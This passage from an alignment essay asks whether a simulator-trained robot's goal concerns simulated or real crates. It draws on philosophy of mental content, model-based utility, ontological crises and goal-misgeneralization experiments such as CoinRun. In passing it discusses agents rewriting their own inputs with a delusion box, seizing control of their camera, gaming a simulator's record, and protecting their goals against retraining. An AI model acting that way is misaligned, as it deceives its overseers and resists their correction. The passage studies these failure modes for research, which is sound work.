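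However, the training algorithm is one of several optimizers involved. Demski observes elsewhere that gradient descent optimized a language model, people optimized gradient descent, and evolution optimized people. The warehouse engineers may have weighed real crates to set the weights of the simulated ones, and they may discard any policy that fails on a real arm. The engineers thus fit the whole arrangement to real crates, even though the algorithm fits K to simulated ones.

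Demski accepts that a word can have two meanings in such cases. If a speaker uses "wire" to mean a hose, the speaker's own efforts tie the word to hoses, while the wider community, which corrects such mistakes, ties it to wires. K might likewise be about simulated crates relative to the algorithm and real crates relative to the firm. Concluding that the robot has a simulator goal therefore requires a reason to give the algorithm priority. The best reason is probably that the algorithm shaped K crate by crate, while the engineers only chose among finished policies.

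### Brains in vats and digital crates

Hilary Putnam reached a similar conclusion about meaning without relying on selection or learning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism and Content Externalism* describes his example of a Martian who has never had contact with trees, but who looks at a blob of paint and forms a mental image exactly like a human's image of a tree. The image is not about trees, because nothing connects the Martian to them. Putnam then considers brains that have always been in vats while a machine supplied their experiences. Their word "tree" is not about trees either. At most, it is about whatever in the machine produces their tree experiences. By the same reasoning, an agent that has never left a simulator has a concept of simulated crates and cannot think about real ones.

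Putnam's example also rules out indirect contact, because the vats arose at random and nobody who knew about trees designed them. But people who have handled crates design warehouse simulators, so a causal chain runs from real crates through the designers to the simulated crates and then to K. A language model has even more contact with real crates, because it has read what people write about them. Its word "crate" may refer to real crates before the model enters any simulator. Putnam's argument therefore applies best to a small policy that starts from random parameters, and even there the causal link through the designers weakens it.

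Chalmers holds that virtual objects are real digital objects and that perception in virtual reality can be accurate. If he is right, and Putnam is right about what such an agent's concepts refer to, the agent need not be under any illusion. When the record lists a crate on a pallet, the agent would be correct to believe that a crate is there, and it would have achieved its goal rather than a substitute.

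Even if a simulated crate is a real digital object, it might not be a real crate. Chalmers counts a virtual calculator as a real calculator because it calculates. Juul (2019), in *Virtual Reality*, objects that virtual things implement only some features of their originals. A simulated crate has a shape and a weight, but nobody can ship apples in it. If simulated and real crates are different kinds of thing that share a few features, then a concept the agent learned from simulated crates does not automatically extend to real ones.

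David Leech Anderson, a philosopher at Illinois State University, offers another, roughly verificationist account of what people immersed in a virtual world mean by "tree". Anderson argues that the truth of their sentences about trees depends on what observers could confirm. If this account applied to the robot, the robot's goal would depend on what the simulator would show it rather than on a particular data structure, so a different program that produced the same observations would satisfy the goal equally well.

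### Simulated crates or crates in general

Every simulated crate is also "a simulated or real crate", so each update that reinforced gripping a simulated crate also reinforced gripping something that fits the broader description. The philosopher Jerry Fodor calls the difficulty of excluding such either-or meanings the disjunction problem. He illustrates a closely related difficulty with a frog that snaps at small, dark, moving things. Suppose that in the frog's surroundings all such things are flies, and all flies are such things. Snapping at flies then fed the frog's ancestors exactly as often as snapping at small, dark, moving things, so it is unclear which of these the frog's visual state is about.

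The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several replies. Ruth Millikan looks at the mechanism that uses the state and identifies what had to be present for that mechanism to do its job. Karen Neander looks at what the visual system can respond to, which doesn't include nutritional value. Manolo Martínez looks for the natural kind that explains why the relevant properties occur together. The last column of the table applies the same reasoning to the robot.

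| Philosopher | What the frog's state is about | What K would be about |
|---|---|---|
| Millikan | Frog food | Something the gripper can lift onto a pallet |
| Neander | A small, dark, moving thing | Something that looks like a crate, simulated or real |
| Martínez | A fly | A crate object in the simulator |

Neander's theory counts against the view that the agent's goal is about simulated things. Training in a simulator includes no real crates, so it can't favor a network for responding to the difference between simulated and real ones. K would then be correct about a real crate if the crate looks right.

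Martínez's theory gives the simulator goal more support. A simulated crate's shape, weight and resistance to the gripper go together because the program assigns them all to one object, while a warehouse crate's go together because of wood and nails. If the explanation of why these properties go together determines the kind, simulated and real crates belong to different kinds. Millikan's theory could support either view, since one can explain the robot's past success by the presence of a simulated object or just by the presence of something it could lift.

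Some philosophers accept that the frog's state has no fully determinate meaning. Karl Bergman, for example, argues that this is tolerable because there is good reason to think human beliefs and desires do not have the same problem. If a small robot policy is more like the frog than like a human, there may be no fact about whether its goal includes real crates.

### Crates, pixels or points

Even if K is about something in the simulator, it might be about the pixels in the camera image instead of the crate. Dretske raised this distance problem with ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets pull them toward magnetic north, and therefore down into sediment with little oxygen, where they thrive. If someone kills them by leading them upward with a bar magnet, it is unclear whether anything inside them has made an error. The magnets have misrepresented where the oxygen-free sediment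 is if their function is to indicate it, but there is no error if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field.

Dretske replied that a creature represents the distant thing if it can learn any number of new ways to detect it, because then no fixed list of nearer signals would fit its behavior. Domain randomization partly meets this condition, since the robot must recognize crates in many colors and under many kinds of lighting. But a frozen policy can't learn new ways to detect a crate, so the list of pixel patterns that trigger K is fixed, though very long.

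Neander's reply does not require continued learning. Training favored responding to certain pixels as a means of responding to crates, not the reverse. The robot would have received no reward for responding to those pixels when no crate had produced them.

The same reasoning helps less with the robot's goal, because stacking crates was a means of earning points. Desires in animals raise a similar problem. A desire for food leads to movement, then eating, then absorbing nutrients and finally greater biological fitness. Papineau proposes that a desire is about the most immediate effect it produces when one treats the desire as a single component of the system. This rules out nutrients and fitness, although critics doubt that it removes all the ambiguity.

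Papineau's proposal would imply that the robot's goal is not about points, but only if a single component of the network drives the whole stacking task. If separate components drive reaching, gripping and placing, each has a more immediate effect of its own, and perhaps none is about crates on pallets.

### Swampman and the crate robot

Donald Davidson imagined particles in a swamp colliding by chance and forming an exact physical replica of him. This Swampman talks and acts as Davidson would. But Swampman has no history of selection or learning, so standard teleosemantics implies that he has no beliefs or desires. Many philosophers find this very hard to accept.

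A copied policy is not a Swampman, because its structure comes from a trained original. But suppose that one firm trains a network in a simulator, another trains one on real crates, and the two networks end up with the same parameters by coincidence. According to a theory that bases goals on history, the two robots have different goals, even though they would do the same thing in every situation.

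Defenders of teleosemantics have several replies. Millikan and Neander hold that the intuition about Swampman is false. People in 1700 could likewise imagine water that was not H₂O, although such water is impossible. Papineau replies that teleosemantics is a theory about the actual world, so a merely possible being is not a counterexample to it. Butlin accepts that Swampman would not immediately be an agent. Bence Nanay instead defines a trait's function by what it would contribute to the organism's fitness, rather than by its history. On this approach, a goal trained in a simulator could be about real things.

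In *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, Demski distinguishes two senses of "optimized". A thing is optimized in the historical sense if some process optimized it, and in the structural sense if assuming that it serves a purpose predicts its features well, however it arose. Swampman's thoughts have meaning in the structural sense, but so does the message "1+1=2" if drifting gas particles happen to spell it. Demski considers either sense acceptable.

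The structural option would weaken the case for a simulator goal. Assuming that the robot's purpose is to stack crates predicts its behavior about as well as assuming that its purpose is to stack simulated crates. The second assumption predicts it better only if the policy relies on peculiarities of the simulator.

### How reference could change after deployment

Putnam also imagined Twin Earth, a planet like Earth except that a different substance, XYZ, fills its rivers and taps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* describes what may happen to Oscar, a man from Earth whom secret agents move to Twin Earth in his sleep. At first, his word "water" still refers to the water on Earth, so he is wrong when he calls the XYZ in his glass "water". As he goes on using the word around XYZ and talking to the locals, it comes to refer to XYZ, though he notices no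 change. Most philosophers who discuss these slow-switching cases think a short visit would not change what he means.

When the robot is delivered, it is in Oscar's position. If the firm has frozen the robot's policy, real crates never change its parameters, so a theory based on learning implies that K remains about simulated crates for as long as the robot works. If the firm keeps training the robot on real crates, K can acquire a new function.

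It is harder to say when this happens. Suppose the robot made ten million successful grips in simulation and adds a thousand real ones each day. After 100 days, real grips make up about 1% of the total, so a theory that weighs the robot's whole history still favors simulated crates. Other theories count only recent selection, and so imply that a penguin's flippers no longer have the function of flight. If only the last few weeks count, K is already about real crates.

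The switch could also have several outcomes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Variations on Slow Switching*, Oscar's new concept might replace the old one or exist alongside it, he might acquire a concept that covers both liquids, or it might be indeterminate which concept his word expresses. For the robot, replacement would lead to a real-only goal, while a concept that covers both kinds of crate would lead to a shared-kind goal. Jane Heal suggests that the switch is complete once remembered samples from the new environment set the standard for what counts as "water". A robot that keeps learning from stored examples could reach that point sooner if engineers deleted the simulated ones.

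Under a historical theory, an agent that alternates between simulated and real tasks from the start would most naturally have a shared-kind goal, because its training included both. The case for a simulator goal is therefore strongest when all the training takes place in simulation.

Engineers could not find out whether an agent's goals are about simulated or real things by asking it. Tyler Burge points out that the judgment "I am thinking, with this very thought, that water is wet" is true whenever someone makes it, whichever liquid the thinker's concept of water picks out. Similarly, a language model that reports wanting crates on pallets may use the same concept in its report as in its goal. The report would then be accurate whether the concept covered simulated crates, real crates or both.

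### Meaning and conduct

Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, shows how poorly a theory of meaning can fit a creature's behavior. The kimu are imaginary animals that were once color-blind. A mutation gave some of them an inner state that they enjoy and that red triggers. Every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the red sunrise, which happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Natural selection favored the mutation only because it kept them away from snorf, so Millikan's theory implies that the state is about the absence of snorf. Yet these kimu would eagerly join a crowd of snorf if someone planted a red flag there.

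Millikan accepts this result but replies that a state can represent something other than what causes it. Similarly, the crate robot's history might make its goal about simulated crates, while its behavior depends on features that simulated and real crates share.

Suppose a more capable robot can tell real crates from simulated ones. It can lift a real crate onto a pallet or use a terminal to add a crate to the simulator's record. Engineers explain what each option does, and the robot chooses the real crate every time. Someone who holds a historical theory could still say that the robot has a simulator goal and makes a mistake with every choice. This would be consistent, but it would not help the firm predict what the robot will do.

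Carolyn Price, who defends a theory similar to Millikan's, holds that we ascribe content to a creature's states to make sense of its behavior. By that standard, the robot's steady preference for real crates would be good evidence that its goal is not about simulated ones. But a robot that has only known simulated crates has had no chance to form that preference. When it discovers that there are two kinds, its choice will depend on how it fits its old goal to its new understanding of the world, and its training history does not determine how it will do this.

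## The view that goals reach the real world

The case for shared-kind and real-only goals starts from the agent's model of the world. If the agent's goal uses concepts from that model, the goal should be about whatever those concepts refer to, which may be real crates.

### Scoring the inferred world

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed such a goal as a remedy for the delusion box, the device that lets an agent rewrite its own inputs. Agents that use the box score their observations. Hibbard's agent instead works in two steps. It infers a model of its environment from everything it has done and observed, then scores the state that the environment is probably in. If h is the agent's history of actions and observations, q its model, and z a possible history of the model's hidden states, the utility is

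u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) u_q(h, z),

where the sum runs over every z. The history includes the agent's actions, so an agent that has rewritten its own input can take this into account.

If one crate in ten slips off the pallet, and a robot with a working camera notices the slip and tries once more, the crate ends up on the pallet with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. A delusion box would replace the camera image with a picture of a full pallet. The robot's model includes the fact that it chose the picture, so the picture gives it no evidence about the crate. If the robot kept stacking, each crate would stay on the pallet with probability 0.9, because the robot couldn't see which ones had slipped.

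| What the robot does | Expected score for the image | Expected score for the inferred state |
|---|---|---|
| Stacks, checks and tries again | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Stacks with the box on | 1 | 0.9 |
| Stands idle with the box on | 1 | 0 |

One of Hibbard's examples has the same structure. An agent earns a point whenever it correctly predicts a variable that it can observe directly. The variable takes a new random value every fourth step and otherwise stays the same. An agent that watches the variable is right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, so it averages 0.875 points per step. With the box on, it would have to guess and would average 0.5.

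The agent leaves its inputs alone because it needs them to do well. In a fully predictable environment it would eventually stop needing them, though it would still gain nothing from the box. Hibbard acknowledges that two examples do not prove the result for a broad class of agents.

Hibbard's agent also differs from a trained policy because people write its utility function, whereas a policy gets its goal, if it has one, from training updates. The nearest trained equivalent is a planning agent whose reward predictor takes the state of a learned world model as input instead of the raw image.

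### When all the data come from a simulator

The utility in Hibbard's equation depends on a variable in the agent's model, not on the environment itself. Hibbard accepts this because no agent can compute its utility directly from the actual state of the world. But if an agent has acted only in a simulator, the environment it models is the simulator.

Hibbard's agent adopts the program q that maximizes P(h | q) × 2^(−|q|), where |q| is the program's length in bits. Two programs might fit the crate robot's observations equally well, one describing a warehouse and the other a planet with a computer simulating a warehouse. As with Cohen's agent that has only seen chess boards, the robot adopts the simpler one. If the second program is 100 bits longer, the robot will consider it about 10³⁰ times less probable. The robot's goal then attaches to the crates in its model of a warehouse, and those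 modeled crates have only ever tracked entries in the simulator's record.

What happens after the robot moves depends on how its goal picks out crates. Hibbard expects designers to supply a specification, such as a description or a set of images, which the agent matches to some structure in its learned model. The match can change as the agent keeps learning, so a robot that revised its model in a real warehouse could match the same specification to real crates. This would be a shared-kind goal, since anything that fitted the specification would count.

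An agent whose goal concerns only the real world must keep its model of that world separate from its model of a make-believe one. Hibbard wants the family dogs to be happy, and uses a mental model to judge whether they are, even when they are out of sight. A film also changes what Hibbard sees, but it updates a model of a make-believe world, which has a very different role in Hibbard's motives. A robot could likewise treat simulated crates as make-believe if it knew of another world to compare them with, but the crate robot has seen only the simulation.

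### Where the agent's corrections are heading

Teleosemantics, which derives the content of a mental state from past selection or learning, ties the robot's crate concept to the crates it trained on. Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, bases content on the concept's future instead. Buckner argues that theories based on learning history face a dilemma. If a state can only represent what it perfectly matched during learning, learners could never make mistakes while learning, but they do. If a looser match is enough, the state matches too many things.

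Buckner's solution is that, in a given environment, a representation is about whatever property it will probably come to indicate better if the agent revises it in response to errors. Suppose an animal mistakes a plastic decoy for a duck. Its duck concept leads it to expect quacking and feathers, and when these don't appear, it learns to give more weight to quacking and less to the features that decoys share with ducks. Revisions like this make the concept a better indicator of ducks, so it was about ducks even when the decoy triggered it.

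The animal can tell without being told that the decoy is not a duck, because it compares its predictions with what it senses. Frogs that would keep snapping at pellets no matter how often they turned out not to be flies have no content of this kind.

This theory and a theory based on training history agree about the crate robot only while it is in the simulator. The table assumes that the robot learns by predicting its inputs, as Buckner's theory requires.

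| The robot's situation | Verdict from training history | Forward-looking verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Still learning in the simulator | Its concept is about simulated crates | Its concept is about simulated crates |
| Frozen and installed in a real warehouse | Still simulated crates | No content of this kind, since the robot can't correct its errors |
| Installed in a real warehouse and still learning | Simulated crates, until it has enough experience of real ones | Real crates from the first day |

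The forward-looking theory also gives a reason to expect concepts that cover both simulated and real crates. Buckner illustrates the theory with a model that treats the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, as a network that must predict its future inputs through a narrow middle layer. That layer is too small to represent everything separately, so the network merges things that predict the same outcomes and separates things that predict different ones. If simulated and real crates slide, stack and resist the gripper in the same way, a robot that learns from both would tend to merge them. If real crates sag and simulated ones never do, the concept might split in two, which Buckner allows for. The theory does not determine which of the two the robot's goal would then follow.

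Buckner helped run an experiment that shows how the theory can settle disputes about content. Ravens guard their food more carefully when a rival can see them, but skeptics held that the ravens respond only to the direction of the rival's gaze. The experimenters taught ravens to watch through a peephole as a person hid food, and then to steal it. Later, the ravens guarded their own food when the peephole was open and they could hear another raven but not see it. They had connected a new cue with being seen. By the same standard, a robot that learned about crates through a camera and then began to detect them by the load on its wheels would be tracking more than an image.

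A weak point of the theory is its reliance on "the environment", which could include more than the simulation. A robot in training occupies a simulated warehouse, but the computer running the simulation is in a real building, and the firm may already have scheduled the robot's delivery. If the environment includes that delivery, the robot's concept of a crate may refer to real crates before the robot has encountered one.

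### Concepts learned before the simulator

Hibbard's and Buckner's accounts both suggest that a robot that never operates outside a simulator has a concept of simulated crates. But before developers train a language model for reward in a simulator, they pretrain it to predict a vast collection of text and often images, mostly made by people who were dealing with the real world.

In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, Turner (2022) builds a training plan around this order. The plan aims to produce an AI that values diamonds, a goal Turner chose because "diamond" is much simpler than "what people value". The network first learns concepts from pretraining on text and images. It then learns to imitate people acting in simulators, some of whom walk toward diamonds because they want them. Trainers start rewarding the network for approaching diamonds only after they transfer it to a real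 robot.

For the crate robot, the argument would run as follows:

1. In pretraining, the network forms a concept of crates because this helps it predict text and photographs about real crates.
2. In the simulator, pictures of simulated crates activate that concept.
3. When stacking earns a point, the update connects the existing concept to stacking. This is a smaller change to the network than building a new concept.
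4. The resulting goal uses a concept that was about real crates before the robot ever entered a simulator.

The first step is plausible, but less so for a model trained only on text. Such a model learns by correcting its predictions of words, so a skeptic could argue that its concept of a crate represents how people write about crates. A model that must also predict photographs is more likely to represent the crates themselves.

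The third step has a more serious problem, because pretraining also supplies the concepts of a simulated crate, a video game and a grader. A commenter on Turner's essay notes that gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, strengthens every input that would have contributed to the desired result, rather than picking one. Suppose the network has one feature for crates in general and another for simulated crates, both equally active in the simulator and both starting with no influence on stacking. Each update would strengthen both equally. In a real warehouse only the general feature would be active, so the tendency to stack would be half as strong as in training, though that might still be enough to make the agent stack real crates.

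Training would do less to strengthen a feature that meant only "this is a simulation." The feature would be active at every moment in the simulator, whether or not the robot earned a point, so it would not help separate good actions from bad ones.

Even if the argument works, it supports a shared-kind goal, which covers both simulated and real crates, more than a real-only one. People also call the boxes in video games crates, and a concept that simulated crates can activate is already broad enough to include simulated crates.

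### Yudkowsky's objection

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect disaster published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that existing methods can at best fit an agent to fairly shallow functions of its sense data and reward, and that no known method uses those inputs to aim the agent's goals at particular objects or events in the environment. Such goals can arise, since people care at least partly about things outside their own heads, but Yudkowsky argues that they would arise by accident rather than by design.

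Part of the objection holds for any learning method, because many different situations can produce the same camera image, and some of them are terrible. A rule about what a webcam shows therefore can't guarantee that everything beyond the webcam is fine. A powerful AI that optimized for the right images would have the same reason as Cohen's agent to take control of what the camera sees.

Training in a simulator avoids part of this difficulty, because the points depend on the simulator's record of the crates, not on a camera image. But those crates are simulated, so the designers still have to get from simulated crates to real ones.

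Yudkowsky makes another argument, which limits how far Buckner's theory applies to goals. An agent's false belief about crates makes its predictions fail, and training then corrects the belief, but no prediction fails when the agent's goal fits the training situations and differs from the intended goal only elsewhere. The robot could therefore acquire an excellent concept of real crates through error correction and use it only to work out how to raise its score.

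### Diamonds and convincing fakes

Turner's plan answers Yudkowsky. Rewards only have to strengthen the right concept in the situations that come up in training, not grade every situation an AI could imagine. Trainers would reward the robot for approaching a diamond and penalize it for approaching a sapphire, a group of chairs or a shiny white object that is not a diamond. Few of the network's existing concepts separate the rewarded scenes from the others as simply as "diamond" does, so Turner expects the updates to connect that concept to the robot's decisions.

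These lessons come early in the plan, before the network knows enough about its training to approach diamonds for an ulterior reason. Later tasks, such as mazes and chess games, also end near a diamond, which keeps strengthening the same concept. When the AI understands that training can change its goals, it has a reason to protect the goal it has, just as a robot that values stacking has a reason to avoid a reward button. Turner presents this as a plausible story with made-up details, and one open question he lists is how to make sure the diamond concept and the diamond goal form at all.

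In the comments below the essay, John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, accepted most of the steps but argued that labeling mistakes would make the plan fail. The dangerous mistake is to reward the robot for a convincing fake, because the concept "looks like a diamond to people" then fits the rewards slightly better than "diamond" does. Training therefore strengthens that concept more, and it guides the robot's choices when the two conflict. Trainers can include fakes in the training and penalize them, but only fakes they can recognize.

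Turner replied that a few such mistakes would leave the robot with a weak second preference alongside a strong preference for diamonds. He added that at this early stage, the network would have the concept of a diamond but no concept of how its trainers assign rewards. Wentworth answered that the network would not need that second concept, because any simple pattern in the mistakes would be enough. They also disagreed about whether "diamond" is as simple a basis for a goal as Turner supposed. Approaching diamonds, owning them and making more of them are different aims, and the network would have to build each from several concepts.

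Wentworth's objection is much stronger when someone wants an agent to value only real outcomes but trains it in a simulator. If one in a hundred rewarded diamonds is a fake, the concept "diamond" fails to account for 1% of the rewards. In the simulated warehouse, every crate the robot earns a point for is fake. The concept "real crate" would account for none of the points unless the network mistook the simulation for reality. The firm could penalize the robot for stacking simulated crates and reward it for stacking real ones, but then it would lose the benefit of training in simulation.

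The same fact is harmless to a shared-kind goal, under which a simulated crate counts as a crate. The risk to that goal comes from concepts that overlap with it. Soares (2022), in *Contra shard theory, in the context of the diamond maximizer problem*, expects Turner's training to produce a mixture of subgoals about glittering things, stones cut in particular styles and being close to diamonds. Turner agrees that the right goal may be hard to produce, but asks why these subgoals would replace a goal about diamonds instead of existing beside it. A crate robot might likewise come to value neat stacks or full-looking pallets as well as crates on pallets, and these preferences could change its choices in a real warehouse.

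An AI that values being near diamonds might at first believe it is a robot with a body, then realize it is a program running on a server farm. Turner leaves open what "near" would mean to it after that. This question would be especially pressing for an agent trained in a simulator. A crate robot that learned that its first ten million crates had been entries in a computer's memory would face a similar problem with "crate", and its earlier training would not have taught it whether those crates counted.

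## The view that training leaves the matter unsettled

A robot that has encountered only simulated crates needs just one concept of a crate. It may be a mistake to ask whether its goal is about simulated crates, real crates or both, because none of its choices has depended on the answer and training would have rewarded it equally in each case. On this view, the question has no answer until the robot discovers that there are two kinds of crate, and the answer then depends on how the robot responds.

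The doubt here is about what the robot will pursue once its world model has changed. It is similar to the doubt that the disjunction problem raised about what the robot's crate-detecting state represents.

### Carrying a goal into a new world model

An agent's goal may refer to things in its world model that are missing from a better model. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis, where an agent's ontology is the set of states and objects in its model. For example, an agent might aim to keep a room at a certain temperature, which its model defines by the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, its goal no longer ranks the states in its model.

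De Blanc proposes a procedure for translating the goal. Each model has a finite number of hidden states. Actions move the model between states with certain probabilities, and each state produces certain sensor readings. A mapping φ gives, for every state s in the new model, the probability φ(o | s) that it corresponds to each state o in the old one. If U₀ is the old utility function, the new one is

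U₁(s) = Σ φ(o | s) U₀(o),

where the sum runs over the old states.

De Blanc chooses φ together with a second mapping, from old states to new ones, by looking for the pair that lets each model best predict the other. The program translates a new state into the old model, takes an action there, translates the result back, and compares it with what the new model predicts. It does the same starting from the old model, and also compares the sensor readings.

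De Blanc tested this on an agent that wants to stand at the right end of a corridor and believes the corridor has four places, when it has five. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, so the agent still wanted to stand at the right end. It matched the new middle place to the old second and third places with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496. If the agent had wanted to stand in the old third place, the new middle place would therefore have been worth about half a point and the new fourth place a full point. Whether that translation would have been right is less clear.

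The crate robot's old model has two states, "crate on the floor" and "crate on a pallet", and stacking leads from the first to the second. Its new model has four states, because it represents simulated and real crates separately. The table shows the value each new state would have under three possible mappings.

| State in the new model | Both kinds count | Only simulated crates count | Only real crates count |
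|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated crate on a pallet | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Real crate on a pallet | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Either kind on the floor | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three mappings can reproduce the old model perfectly. If we translate "crate on the floor" into a simulated crate on the floor, stack it, and translate back, we get "crate on a pallet", as the old model predicts. This calculation never involves a real crate, so it works whether or not real crates count. The same calculation works with a real crate, whether or not simulated crates count.

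De Blanc's full procedure breaks the tie because it also uses the old model to predict the new one. Under the mapping that counts only simulated crates, a real crate on a pallet translates into "crate on the floor", and the old model wrongly predicts a picture of an empty pallet. The mapping that counts only real crates makes the same mistake about simulated ones. If real and simulated crates look and behave alike, the procedure therefore gives the robot a shared-kind goal. That goal would also count any convincing fake that responded to the robot's actions as a crate does.

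This result is little help in predicting what a trained robot would do, because training does not install de Blanc's procedure. De Blanc calls the procedure ad hoc and notes that it is impractical for large models. De Blanc's paper ends with a case closer to the robot's, in which an agent has a single model but has utilities for only some of the model's states and must extend them to the rest. Krakovna and Kramar's training-compatible goal set contains every such extension.

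### The pointers problem

John Wentworth argues in *The Pointers Problem* that human values also depend on a model. People mostly care about things they infer rather than sense directly, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness. These things are latent variables in a person's model of the world. People want them to actually be a certain way, not just to look that way. Someone who hopes that a missing friend is alive and happy wants this to be true even if no news ever comes. But a person might also want ghosts to be happy, and ghosts might exist only in that person's model.

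The pointers problem is to work out what, if anything, in the world or in another model corresponds to such a variable, and what "corresponds" means. Wentworth thinks some variables do correspond to something. Even an alien with a very different model could recognize the pattern people call "tree", because examining one tree gives information about others.

By this test, the robot's concept of a crate extends to real crates if what it has learned about simulated crates helps it predict real ones. Engineers design simulators so that it will. However, simulated crates may resemble one another more closely than they resemble real crates, so they also form a narrower pattern. The robot's goal could concern both kinds of crate or only simulated ones.

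Watching the robot in the simulator would not help engineers decide between them. Wentworth points out that no one can tell from a person's choices how much that person values the happiness of strangers whom the choices will never affect. Similarly, if nothing the robot does in the simulator affects a real crate, its behavior there is not direct evidence of whether it values real crates.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the problems of agents that are part of the world they model. Such an agent is much smaller than its world, so it must rely partly on high-level models of things like tables and chairs, and these models may not match its more detailed ones. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that everything people value exists only in high-level models. This lets people keep their values when their understanding of physics changes radically. In a footnote, they write that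 they would also like to be able to say what happens when the high-level model changes radically.

The robot's discovery might change either level of its model. If it learns only that its crates were made of electrical states instead of wood, it could keep its goal, just as people kept caring about chairs after learning about quantum physics. If it learns that there are two kinds of crate and that it can sometimes have only one of them, its high-level model has changed, and its old goal does not determine which kind it should choose.

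### CoinRun

The best-known experiment on goals that training leaves unsettled used CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on randomly generated levels in which the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. Reaching the coin earned 10 points, and nothing else earned any. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This happened with all ten random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance elements of a training run.

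Langosco and colleagues call it goal misgeneralization when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) reports a later test in which a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, while a program that just cycled through three rightward moves got it in 55.50%.

It is hard to tell exactly what goal the agents had learned. As in the robot arm experiment by Marangola and colleagues, training produced an actor, or policy, and a critic that estimated future reward. Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it kept moving right and passed through. The critic's estimate was typically highest just before the wall, where the coin had been in training. The critic had learned to assign high value to being at the wall,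 although the actor had learned to move right. Whether a coin was visible made no significant difference to the critic's estimate in 950 test images.

The two components were directed at different goals, and neither goal was the coin. "The agent's goal" might therefore not refer to one thing, even when the agent behaves competently and consistently.

Later work suggests a simpler explanation of why the agents ignored the coin. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) found signs that a CoinRun agent's internal state did not represent the coin. If so, the agent was not undecided between the coin and the end of the level, because its model included only the end of the level. Similarly, a crate robot whose network does not distinguish simulated crates from real ones would respond to both in the same way and have nothing to be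 undecided about.

### Habits and intermediate steps

If reward only strengthens the computations behind rewarded actions, as Turner argues, training may not give an agent a single overall goal. The crate robot might instead learn separate habits of approaching any crate in view, lifting when its gripper has closed on something, and lowering its arm over a pallet. Together these habits fill pallets in the simulator, though none of them has filling pallets as its goal.

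A robot like this might handle an ontological crisis fairly easily, because most of its habits don't depend on whether a crate is real. A crate in view would still trigger the first habit. But if the robot found a terminal that could add crates to the simulator's record, it would probably ignore the terminal, because none of its habits would apply. This might look like a preference for real crates, even though the robot had never compared real crates with simulated ones.

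Agents can learn to pursue a step toward the reward and keep pursuing it when it is no longer useful. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in a maze with twice as many chests as keys. Each chest took one key to open, and only opening chests earned reward. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes they spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys displayed in their inventory.

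Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) proved in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that giving even a little value to an intermediate step can lead to the worst possible result. They distinguish terminal goals, which someone wants for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which are means to something else. In their example, an agent waits in a starting state worth 0, passes through an intermediate state worth −1 and reaches a goal worth many points. It then returns to the start, where it usually waits a long time for another chance. If the reward function gives the intermediate state a little extra value because it leads to the goal, the best policy under that function can be to stay in the intermediate state forever, losing a point of true reward per step.

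For the crate robot, the intermediate step could be holding a crate. Suppose the robot values each stacked crate at 20 points and each step spent holding a crate at 1 point. A new crate arrives after an average wait of w steps, and the robot holds it for one step and stacks it in the next. Stacking is then worth an average of 21/(w + 2) points per step, while holding the same crate forever is worth 1 point per step.

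If the wait in the simulator averages 5 steps, stacking is worth 3 points per step and the robot stacks every crate. If the wait in the real warehouse averages 100 steps, stacking is worth about 0.21 points per step, and a robot that planned for this goal would pick up one crate and never put it down. The better plan switches from stacking to holding at an average wait of 19 steps. Training with short waits would never have exposed the problem, even though the robot's values were the same throughout.

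Marklund and colleagues study reward functions that people write or infer from human choices, not goals that agents form for themselves. They describe an earlier experiment in which a reward function learned from human feedback gave points for climbing a ladder in the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. A trained policy could confuse means and ends in the same way, as the agents that collected useless keys seem to have done, but the proof does not show how often this happens.

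### What could settle the goal later

The network may learn the simplest goal that fits its training. In the maze experiments of *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024), agents always learned to go to a location instead of looking for a feature of the goal, possibly because location was simpler to learn. For the crate robot, a shared-kind goal seems simpler, since a goal limited to one kind of crate needs an extra test to tell the kinds apart.

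But what is simple for a network can depend on arbitrary details. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow line in a maze, then had them choose between a yellow gem and a red line. The agents chose the gem 89% of the time, apparently favoring color over shape. To find out why, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze. The agents received images as separate red, green and blue channels. Yellow appears in both the red and green channels, so an agent could learn to find the yellow line through either one. When 100 agents that differed only in their random seed had to choose between a red line and a green line, those with a clear preference were split about evenly.

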